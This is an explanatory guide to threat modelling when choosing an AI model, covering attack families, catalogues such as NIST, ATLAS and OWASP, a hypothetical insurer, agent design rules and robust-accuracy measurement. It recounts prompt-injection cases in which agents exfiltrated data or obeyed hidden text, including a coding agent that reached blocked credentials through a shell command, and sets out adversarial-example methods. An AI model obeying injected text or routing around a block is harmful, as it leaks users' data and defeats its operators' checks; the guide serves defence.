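# Threat modelling when choosing an AI model: which attacks a candidate is vulnerable to

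## Background: models, attackers and the moment of choice

Threat modelling is a practice from computer security in which the people responsible for a system work out in advance who might attack it, how they might do it, and what harm a successful attack would do to those responsible. Infosecurity Magazine sums it up in four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough.

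An organisation choosing an AI model can ask these questions about each model it is considering (a candidate). Models differ enough for the answers to affect the choice. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, ran the same attacks against four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its testers found hundreds of reliable ways past the safeguards of the two weakest models and none past those of the two strongest.

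### Models and the systems around them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the function fits a body of examples. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference work on attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sort AI systems into predictive and generative ones. A predictive model assigns a label or a number to each input. Recognition models are predictive: an image classifier labels a photograph, and a malware classifier labels a file as harmful or harmless. A generative model produces new content. A language model is a generative model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or token, from the text so far. Language models get most of the public attention, but in March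 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still counted most industrial applications of AI as predictive.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. After sending the model a task, a program repeatedly uses the model's output to select a tool and fill in its inputs, runs the tool, and adds the result to the next prompt. Text that an attacker places in a result can therefore influence the agent's next action.

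In all these cases the model is one component of a deployed system, which also includes the instructions, tools, data, filters and permissions in actual use. Much of the risk depends on how these parts fit together. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis from the security firm NCC Group, describes a simple architecture. A server holds protected records. Customers reach it through an interface that checks what each of them may see and passes their messages to a language model, which can also query the server. If the model compares financial records and can read those of several customers at once, a customer can try to use it to obtain a stranger's records, which the interface would not let them open directly. Restricting the model to the records of the customer who is asking closes that route, although the model remains as easy to manipulate as before. nccdavid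 advises treating the model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything that one would deny an outsider.

Safeguards are the filters, classifiers and permission checks placed around a model. They are separate from the resistance to attack that the model itself gained in training. Customers reach a hosted model over the internet, and its developer often runs its own safeguards, in which case a test measures the model and safeguards together. Anthropic, for example, runs separate AI classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, in addition to safety training, access controls and monitoring. Anthropic notes that the classifiers might change over time, so an adopter who repeats a test months later may get a different result from a model with the same name.

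### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states which assets the organisation wants to protect, what the attacker is trying to achieve, and what the attacker knows and can reach or control. It must also define what counts as harm, so that testers can tell a successful attack from a failed one.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three categories from general computer security and add a fourth for generative models. In the first three, an attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, or obtain private information. The fourth is misuse, where someone wants the model to produce things that its owner has tried to prevent. Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Some can only send queries, while others can edit a document or web page that the model will later read, contribute to the training data, or change the weights directly.

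*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that instructs a language model to score each CV against an employer's requirements. One applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The asset is a shortlist that reflects the employer's requirements, and the attacker's goal is an undeserved place on it. The applicant needs to know very little, perhaps only that employers use such systems. The applicant's access is limited to submitting one document through the ordinary application form. That document is the attack surface, the place where an attacker's content can reach the model.

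Suppose the employer also lets the same system search other applicants' files and send email. An attacker could then use the hidden text to try to extract personal data, so the employer needs a new threat model even though the language model has not changed. For the worst case, David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, and the strict definition of Vassilev and colleagues also includes full knowledge of its training data and design. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access covers the many positions in between, such as knowing a model's architecture without its weights. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, and testers use them mainly to learn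 how a model fares against the worst-case adversary. For an open-weight model, part of that assumption is true, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download and inspect.

A hosted model with secret weights is harder to attack because outsiders have only black-box access. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that some attack texts developed on open-weight models also work against closed ones. Some services also return the probabilities behind each output, which gives an attacker more information.

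### The main families of attack

The technical literature names dozens of attacks. Most of those that concern an adopter belong to a few families:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it, as when marks on a stop sign lead a vehicle's vision system to classify it as a speed limit.
- Prompt injection uses text or images to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when they arrive in content that the model reads for its user, as with the CV.
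- A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer or operator trained or instructed it to refuse.
- Poisoning corrupts a model through its training data or weights, and one possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Extraction uses queries to recover private data from a model or its surroundings, or to build a copy of the model that performs about as well.

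Attackers can also try to exhaust a system's computing power or run up its owner's bill. For an adopter, poisoning differs somewhat from the other attacks because it may have happened before the candidate model came on the market.

### Software flaws and statistical weaknesses

Buyers of ordinary software have an established way to handle known flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each flaw a public identifier, and the record usually lists which versions are affected and which contain the repair. For example, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes an October 2026 entry, CVE-2026-96893, for the software-development platform GitLab. The flaw affects releases from 19.1 up to but excluding 19.2.8, along with early releases of 19.3 and 19.4. An administrator can check the version in use and, if it is affected, install the update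 that fixes the flaw.

That GitLab flaw involves a language model, and GCVE files it in a category for products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directions. The catalogued fault is in the product, where GitLab's programmers could repair it. A model's own tendency to obey hostile text would normally get no such entry. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to security flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks altogether.

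The chip-maker NVIDIA defends this division in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. The company argues that the catalogue exists to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, whereas susceptibility to adversarial inputs is a statistical property of models as a class. An entry stating that a given model is open to such inputs would not help anyone repair it. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored, since these are a specific file that users can identify and remove. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in keeping models out of the catalogue, but the CVE programme's own working group on AI also places most problems in applications rather than in models, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025).

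This seems right as an account of what the catalogue can usefully hold, but it leaves the adopter's question open. Every model is susceptible to some degree, and FAR.AI's comparison suggests that the differences between models can be very large.

Developers cannot simply patch a model against prompt injection, as they can with an older flaw, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent safeguard, because a model receives its instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise its instructions or by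 marking outside material as data. But David C judges that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that points in the same direction: if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result doesn't establish how hard such prompts are to find. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing before release, because it can make attacks take more effort than most attackers will put in. An adopter can thus usually learn the rate at which attacks on a candidate succeed, measured as a share of attempts or of test scenarios, and a developer's improvements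 raise or lower that rate.

Adopters also cannot rely on hearing about a model's weaknesses as they would with software. Organisations often cannot audit a model's weights as they can audit open-source code. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that users of hosted services may not see which version they are using, and that a problem may be impossible to reproduce after the provider makes a change. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Where a channel exists, the developer decides how to respond. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes from experience as head of FAR.AI that laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not guarantee any action. There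 is no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks yet, though Anthropic has published a five-level draft for cybersecurity. An adopter who finds no reports on a candidate model in the public databases has therefore learned very little about its security.

### Why the choice comes first

An adopter who discovers a serious weakness after launch can rarely fix it by changing the model's weights. They can wait for the developer to fix it, add safeguards, restrict how the model is used, or replace the model, which gets harder as more comes to depend on it.

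The work of changing models varies a great deal between applications. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code repositories whose owners had moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. Applications that only send prompts needed a median of 6 added lines of code. Agents needed 63, and applications built on a fine-tuned model, one trained further on the owner's examples, needed 693. In a smaller sample that two people had checked by hand, agents and other complex applications needed between 224 and 411. These counts probably understate the work of moving away from an insecure model, because most of the owners stayed with the same provider, typically taking the designated successor, and only 8% switched to another company. Few owners seem to have tested much, since only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

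Replacing a model carefully is a larger job, as *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) shows using the example of the software company Verint. Verint's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on a model that was about to be withdrawn. Eleven candidates passed the company's internal vetting on issues such as bias, privacy, licensing and cost. The team then tested them for output format, correctness, speed and style, and chose two replacements because none met every need alone. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, but *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes an enterprise search product whose prompts became less effective as the underlying models changed. Verint's six-step procedure does not include a test of resistance to attack, which would add to the work.

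The US defence department is an extreme case, though it dropped its model because of a dispute with Anthropic over permitted military uses, not because of attacks. Early in 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk and gave itself six months to remove the Claude models. A person close to the contractor Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models was simple and the difficulty was in everything that staff had built around the model. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, users would lose workflows and agents, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven targeting software. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department took about eight months to stop using Claude, some two months longer than planned, because the model was built into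 several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report that draws on the BBC.

The first choice of model isn't permanent, because providers withdraw hosted models on their own schedule and customers can't keep running an old version as they could with a software library. Casey and colleagues have had to replace models roughly every 12 months, and each replacement is a new candidate with its own weaknesses. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from withdrawn models came after the shutdown date, when there is little time to assess a replacement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing its publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, but its notice for preview versions can be as short as two weeks.

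## From a planned use to a list of relevant attacks

An adopter can turn a planned use into a list of relevant attacks in five steps:

1. List every input to the model and who can write to it.
2. List what the model can read, change or send.
3. State the worst result that these permissions allow.
4. Decide what an attacker is likely to know and how often they can try.
5. Go through the known attacks and keep only those that fit the answers.

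The first four steps require little knowledge of AI research, and the staff who run the process today can often do them better than a security specialist. The fifth step uses published catalogues of attacks.

### An insurer with two planned uses

A hypothetical motor insurer wants an agent to handle incoming email about claims. The agent would use a hosted language model to read each message and its attachments, find the claim, update the record and reply to the sender. The insurer also wants a classifier to check photographs of damaged cars. It would pay a claim for less than £2,000 without an employee looking at it if the classifier finds that the photograph matches the damage claimed. A small supplier offers the classifier as a file that the insurer would run on its own computers.

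Anyone who knows the claims address can write to the agent. Garages write the repair estimates that claimants attach, and other drivers and their solicitors send letters. Only staff and the agent can edit the claim record, but it contains text copied from earlier emails and an online form. An attacker who gets a sentence into the record can therefore reach the agent days later, through a source that the insurer regards as internal.

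Researchers at Noma Security used this route against Salesforce's customer-service agent, as the software developer Simon Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. They hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it put customers' email addresses in an image's URL, and loading the image sent those email addresses to the researchers' server. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw.

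The insurer's agent could read bank details and medical reports, change the status and payment details of a claim, and email anyone. At worst, it would pay a false claim into an attacker's account or send one claimant's medical report to another. The classifier can only output a label, so its worst single mistake costs £2,000. The larger danger is that an attacker finds a way to fool it that works on many claims.

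Neither attacker is likely to have the model's weights. But people who email the agent see its replies, and they can easily send hundreds of messages from new addresses. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 messages would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone testing the photograph classifier has to file a claim under a named policy for each attempt. That protection disappears if the insurer's app immediately shows customers that a photograph has failed and lets them upload another.

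### What the catalogues supply and lack

For the fifth step, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is probably the best place to start, because it links each attack on a predictive model to the attacker's goal and the capabilities required. These capabilities are control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the model's source code or the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to query the model. An adopter can cross off attacks that need a capability no plausible attacker has. For example, planting a backdoor through training data and then using it requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, so a claimant who can only submit photographs cannot do it alone.

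Vassilev and colleagues do not claim to be exhaustive, as the field produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. They do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. They also leave ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies. An adopter who copies the identifiers in their index should check for corrections, because NIST's web page for their report has listed an error on one of the report's pages since June 2025.

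STRIDE, a method that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, covers the ordinary attacks. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of the system and considers all six for each component and data flow. For the insurer, spoofing would include an email forged to look as if it came from a garage. Repudiation would include a missing log, because nobody could then establish which email led the agent to change a payment. STRIDE is less helpful for attacks on the model itself. A single prompt injection can count as tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege at once, and jailbreaks don't clearly fit any of the six categories.

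MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a database of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, each technique is based on published research or a documented incident. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies in September 2025, and EC-Council later counted 57, along with 170 techniques. That is too many techniques for most adopters to consider one by one. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts techniques by the evidence behind them. Techniques labelled "feasible" have worked in a research setting, so an adopter short of time could leave them until last.

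OWASP, a community of software-security practitioners, publishes shorter, ranked lists. For its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against real incidents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking. The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

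Prompt injection came first in OWASP's top ten, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", giving a model more power to act than is safe. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident data alone. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so heavily that few clean attacks reach the incident databases. That may be part of the reason, but these databases also mostly leave out weaknesses in models themselves.

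The OWASP list also includes failures that need no attacker. Misinformation, in seventh place, is often just a model's mistake. An adopter has to plan for mistakes too, but testing a candidate against attacks won't measure them. OWASP has a separate list for agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows that this list includes poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Neither list helps much with an image classifier.

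None of these catalogues gives an attack's success rate against a particular candidate. An adopter can use them to decide what to test but has to find the results elsewhere.

### The insurer's two lists

Indirect prompt injection ranks first for the email agent because strangers write its inputs and its permissions let it directly cause both of the worst results. The same attack can arrive through the claim record. Forged sender addresses also rank near the top, since someone who convincingly poses as a garage might get a payment redirected without manipulating the model.

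Two attacks belong lower on the list: sending huge attachments to run up the insurer's bill, and trying to make the agent reveal its instructions, which might include the amount above which an employee checks a claim. Jailbreaks for dangerous content can go near the bottom, because a claimant who wants such content can find a more convenient chatbot. Copying the model can also go there, because it would mainly hurt the model's developer.

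The insurer does not control whether claimants' writing ends up in a hosted model's training data, so it can treat poisoning as a question for the developer. That would change if the insurer fine-tuned a model on its old correspondence, because claimants would have written part of the training data.

Adversarial examples are clearly relevant to the photograph classifier, because claimants control the whole image and can alter it before uploading. But a fraudster can also send a real photograph of someone else's damaged car, or an AI-generated one. These are not necessarily adversarial examples, because the classifier may describe the visible damage correctly. Both methods achieve the same goal and require less skill, and a candidate that resisted every altered image would still approve these photographs. The insurer therefore needs a separate check on where a photograph came from, whichever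 classifier it picks.

Poisoning stays on the classifier's list because the supplier's file could already contain a backdoor, though only a claimant who knows the trigger could use it. Also, if the insurer retrains the classifier on past claims, fraudsters can submit photographs intended for the training set. Because the insurer's staff would still assign the labels, the fraudsters would be limited to what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning.

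Prompt injection does not apply to this classifier, because it takes no instructions. It would apply if the insurer instead chose a language model that accepts images, since a claimant could write an instruction on a sheet of paper and photograph it on the bonnet. Two candidates for the same task can therefore need different lists of attacks, so the adopter should repeat the fifth step for each kind of model it is considering.

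### Two quick tests for agents

Going through all five steps takes time, but two rules of thumb can identify the most dangerous designs in a few minutes. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls some of the content can use prompt injection to make the model send them the private data.

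The insurer's agent has all three features. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, and Willison thinks the outgoing route is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing network requests, although hidden instructions can still distort an answer.

A developer can easily think the outgoing route is closed when it is still open. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that its Claude chat assistant could open, so that an attacker could not get Claude to build an address containing private data and open it. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. As Willison recounts, Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links one at a time. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

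The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. If the insurer stopped its agent from sending anything, the agent would pass this test but could still approve a false claim.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this gap. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
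- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally, where changing state includes actions such as editing a record.

If a task requires all three, Meta advises against letting the agent work autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the adopter should have another reliable way to validate them.

The insurer could remove A by accepting email only from trusted senders, but then most claimants could not use the service. Without B, the agent could not look up a claim. The remaining option is to remove C by having the agent draft replies and changes to the record for an employee to approve. The insurer could also split the work between two sessions, one that reads the email and extracts a claim number and a date, and another that uses these to update the record. This helps only if software checks that the extracted values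 are a number and a date, because a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instructions into the second session.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail. An agent with only A and C can do damage if the adopter defines "sensitive systems" too narrowly. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and posts on a company's public account can embarrass the company even if it has no private data.

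Human approval may also be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before acting. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

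Anthropic was promoting that checker, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so employees guarding real payments might do better. The fall over a session still seems a warning for an insurer whose staff would approve hundreds of changes a day. Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the insurer's staff should approve only a few consequential actions, such as a change of bank account, rather than every step.

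Neither test depends on which model the system uses. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the automated checker. With a comparable checker, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models they tested. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach. The quick tests mainly show an adopter how much the choice of model matters. If a design fails them, the model's own resistance may be all that prevents the worst result.

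### Priorities by type of deployment

The table rates the main families of attack for typical versions of seven deployments. The ratings are judgements that combine how easily an attacker can reach the model with how much harm an attack would do, and the details of a use can change them. "Extraction" covers stealing private data as well as copying the model. The last row describes a way of running a model, so an adopter should read it with the row for the planned use.

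| Deployment | Adversarial examples | Indirect prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Poisoning and backdoors | Extraction | Forced costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summariser | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Public chatbot | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Document-search assistant | Low | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Email or browser agent | Low | High | Low | Low | High | Medium |
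| Coding agent | Low | High | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Image or fraud classifier | High | None | None | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Raised | Raised | Raised | High | As for the use | As for the use |

No attack is rated high for an internal summariser because the summariser can only produce text for an employee who could also read the original. The rating for injection should rise if people act on the summaries without checking them, as with the CVs in the recruitment example.

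Anyone can use a public chatbot as often as they like, usually anonymously, and its answers appear under the company's brand. The delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found they could make it swear. Open access also makes attacks that run up the company's bill a high priority. OWASP moved this risk from tenth place to sixth in 2026, and Invicti notes that a single crafted request can trigger expensive computation, particularly in models that reason at length. A limit on the number of requests is therefore not enough without a limit on spending.

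A document-search assistant draws on private files, and outsiders have often written some of them. Willison describes an attack that used a PDF with white text on a white background. When a user of the workplace software Notion asked its agent to summarise the file, the hidden text contained instructions for the agent to collect the names and revenues of the user's clients and put them into a web search that the attacker could read. Extraction also ranks high because employees may be curious about files they aren't allowed to open. If the assistant can search those files, it may reveal their contents when an employee asks, even without hidden text.

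Email and browser agents routinely read content from strangers, and they often have access to their user's accounts. An agent can leak data even by sending a message to its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside servers. Opening such an email could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

A coding agent reads documentation and software written by strangers, on a computer that often holds passwords and access keys. The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page made to look like a programming guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity followed them and collected the user's cloud credentials. The tool's file reader blocked access to the credentials file, so the model printed the file with a shell command. An adopter should therefore list everything an agent could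 reach with any of its tools, including files that one tool blocks.

Fraud and malware classifiers face people who profit from a wrong label and control much of the input. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion attacks on detectors of malware, malicious PDFs and network intrusions. An attacker has even more freedom with a photograph of a car, because it still looks like a car after small changes.

Attackers who find out which open-weight model an adopter self-hosts can download it and practise on it privately, which makes most attacks easier to prepare. The adopter also has to supply any safeguards that a hosting developer would have run. Poisoning gets the high rating because the adopter is responsible for the file, and somebody other than the original developer may have altered it. The insurer's classifier carries a similar risk, even though its weights are not public, because the insurer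 would run a file from a small supplier whose training data it has not seen. The insurer should therefore rate poisoning higher than the table does for classifiers in general.

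## Adversarial examples against recognition models, in the laboratory and in the field

In the laboratory, an attacker who controls the whole image, as the insurer's claimants would, nearly always defeats an ordinary image classifier. Attacks on commercial products have had much more mixed results, and people who evade these products for profit seem mostly to use simpler tricks. A laboratory result can therefore make a candidate look weaker or stronger than it will be in use.

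### How a small change crosses a decision boundary

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It scores every possible label and outputs the highest-scoring one. The images for which two labels tie for the highest score form the decision boundary between those labels. An attacker looks for a small change to the pixel values that moves the image across the boundary, ideally one too small for a person to notice.

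A linear classifier shows why small changes to an input can change a model's output. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it takes four pixels and outputs "damaged" if the total is above zero. To lower the total, an attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.05 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
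|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original brightness | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Altered brightness | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.1 |

The weights' sizes sum to 8, so changing each input by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.4 and changes the label. With more inputs, the attacker can make each change smaller. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the weights had the same average size as here, a change of 0.0001 in each input would move the score by about 0.6. The attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of that size would mostly cancel out.

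Neural networks are not linear, but attackers can treat them as roughly linear near a given image. Their general problem is to take an image x with the correct label y and find a change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's output is), ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. The rule for measuring size is called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, as in the example. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few values if the rest change very little.

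The fast gradient sign method solves this problem approximately in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which changing each input would raise the loss. They then move every input by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

For the linear classifier, this gives exactly the altered pixels in the table. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can fail. Projected gradient descent uses small steps instead. After each one, the attacker trims any change that exceeds the bound and recomputes the gradient at the new image.

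The same mathematics applies to other kinds of input, such as Windows malware, but *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that an attacker can follow the gradient there only if they can turn the altered features back into a real program.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute its gradient directly. Those with only black-box access have two alternatives, repeated queries and transfer.

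How a query attack works depends on what the service returns. If it returns a confidence score, the attacker can change a small patch of the image, keep the change if confidence in the correct label falls, and try another patch. If it returns only a label, they can start from an image that the model already misreads and gradually make it more like the photograph they want to use, checking that the model still misreads it. Both methods can take hundreds or thousands of queries, far more than a fraudster could make if each one required filing a claim.

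An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target. They train or download a substitute model for the same task, run a white-box attack on it, and send the result to the target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested attacks on Magika, a Google model that identifies file types, with and without access to its weights. With the weights, they fooled Magika on 90% of test files by changing at most ten bytes. Without them, changes of up to ten bytes designed on a single substitute model, trained from a different random starting point, worked on only 35%. When they designed the changes to fool several substitutes at once, the success rate approached that of the attack using Magika's weights. Keeping the weights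 secret therefore helps much less against an attacker willing to train several substitutes.

### Robust accuracy and the trouble with measuring it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered the inputs as damagingly as a stated limit allows. Testers can only try the attacks they have, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack may lower it.

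The standard defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of testing methods, describes this as a min-max problem: the attacker chooses changes that maximise the loss, and the developer chooses weights that minimise this maximum. Because the developer must run an attack at every step, training takes much more computation. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the increase at between 100 and more than 1,000 times.

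Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical proof that no change to a given image within the bound can alter its label. The proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, but obtaining it can require a much less accurate model. One certified model on the RobustBench leaderboard has proofs for 32.24% of the test images and correctly labels only 44.73% of them when they are unaltered.

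Early tests often greatly overstated how robust models were. Some defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary, so gradient attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed close to the original inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got around seven of nine defences from papers a leading conference had just accepted.

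*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack in response to this problem. AutoAttack combines four attacks that can fail on different models and different images, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The attacks have no settings to tune, so developers cannot make their own defence look good by running them badly. In the paper's tests of more than 50 defended models, AutoAttack often showed that the published robustness figures were over ten percentage points too high.

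*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, so that buyers and researchers can compare models under the same conditions. Because developers may end up with defences that withstand this test and little else, *RobustBench* also invites outsiders to attack the entries with methods adapted to each model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Under these further attacks, one entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% with AutoAttack to 64.20%, and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%.

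### The best results and their cost

RobustBench's most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In April 2026 the top model on this test had an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered photographs and 73.71% under attack. An undefended model on the same leaderboard had an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered photographs and zero under attack.

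Comparing those two entries understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust. The top model scores only about one percentage point lower than the undefended one, but it is much larger and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. The best ordinary models for CIFAR-10 reach 99.5%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same design, or of a similar design when there was no figure for the same one. The table gives averages in per cent, with the loss in percentage points.

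| Test and bound | Robust models | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 |

ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs, is the closest of these to the insurer's task. The averages include old models, and newer ones do better. Even so, the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% ordinary accuracy, about 13 points below the best ordinary model.

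A robust model is worth its loss in accuracy only if attacks are frequent enough. Raff and colleagues calculate the break-even point by assuming that every attack beats the ordinary model, that no attack beats the robust one, and that all mistakes cost the same. The two models then break even when the loss in accuracy equals the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth choosing.

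The average loss on ImageNet is about nine times what that allows. Suppose also that the robust model stops only 46.69% of attacks, in line with its average robust accuracy. If attacks make up 1% of inputs, a successful attack would have to cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary mistake before the robust model was worth using. That is conceivable for the insurer, because many ordinary mistakes would only send a genuine claim to an employee for a few minutes, while a successful fraud could cost £2,000. But the calculation only holds if fraudsters make the kind of small changes that the robust model can resist.

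### What a robust-accuracy figure assumes

A robust-accuracy figure holds for one norm, one bound and one dataset, and can change a lot if any of them changes. The best model on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs but 100 categories, has a robust accuracy of 42.66%, 31 points below the best on CIFAR-10 with the same norm and bound. The insurer can't tell much from either figure about how a classifier would do on photographs of dented cars.

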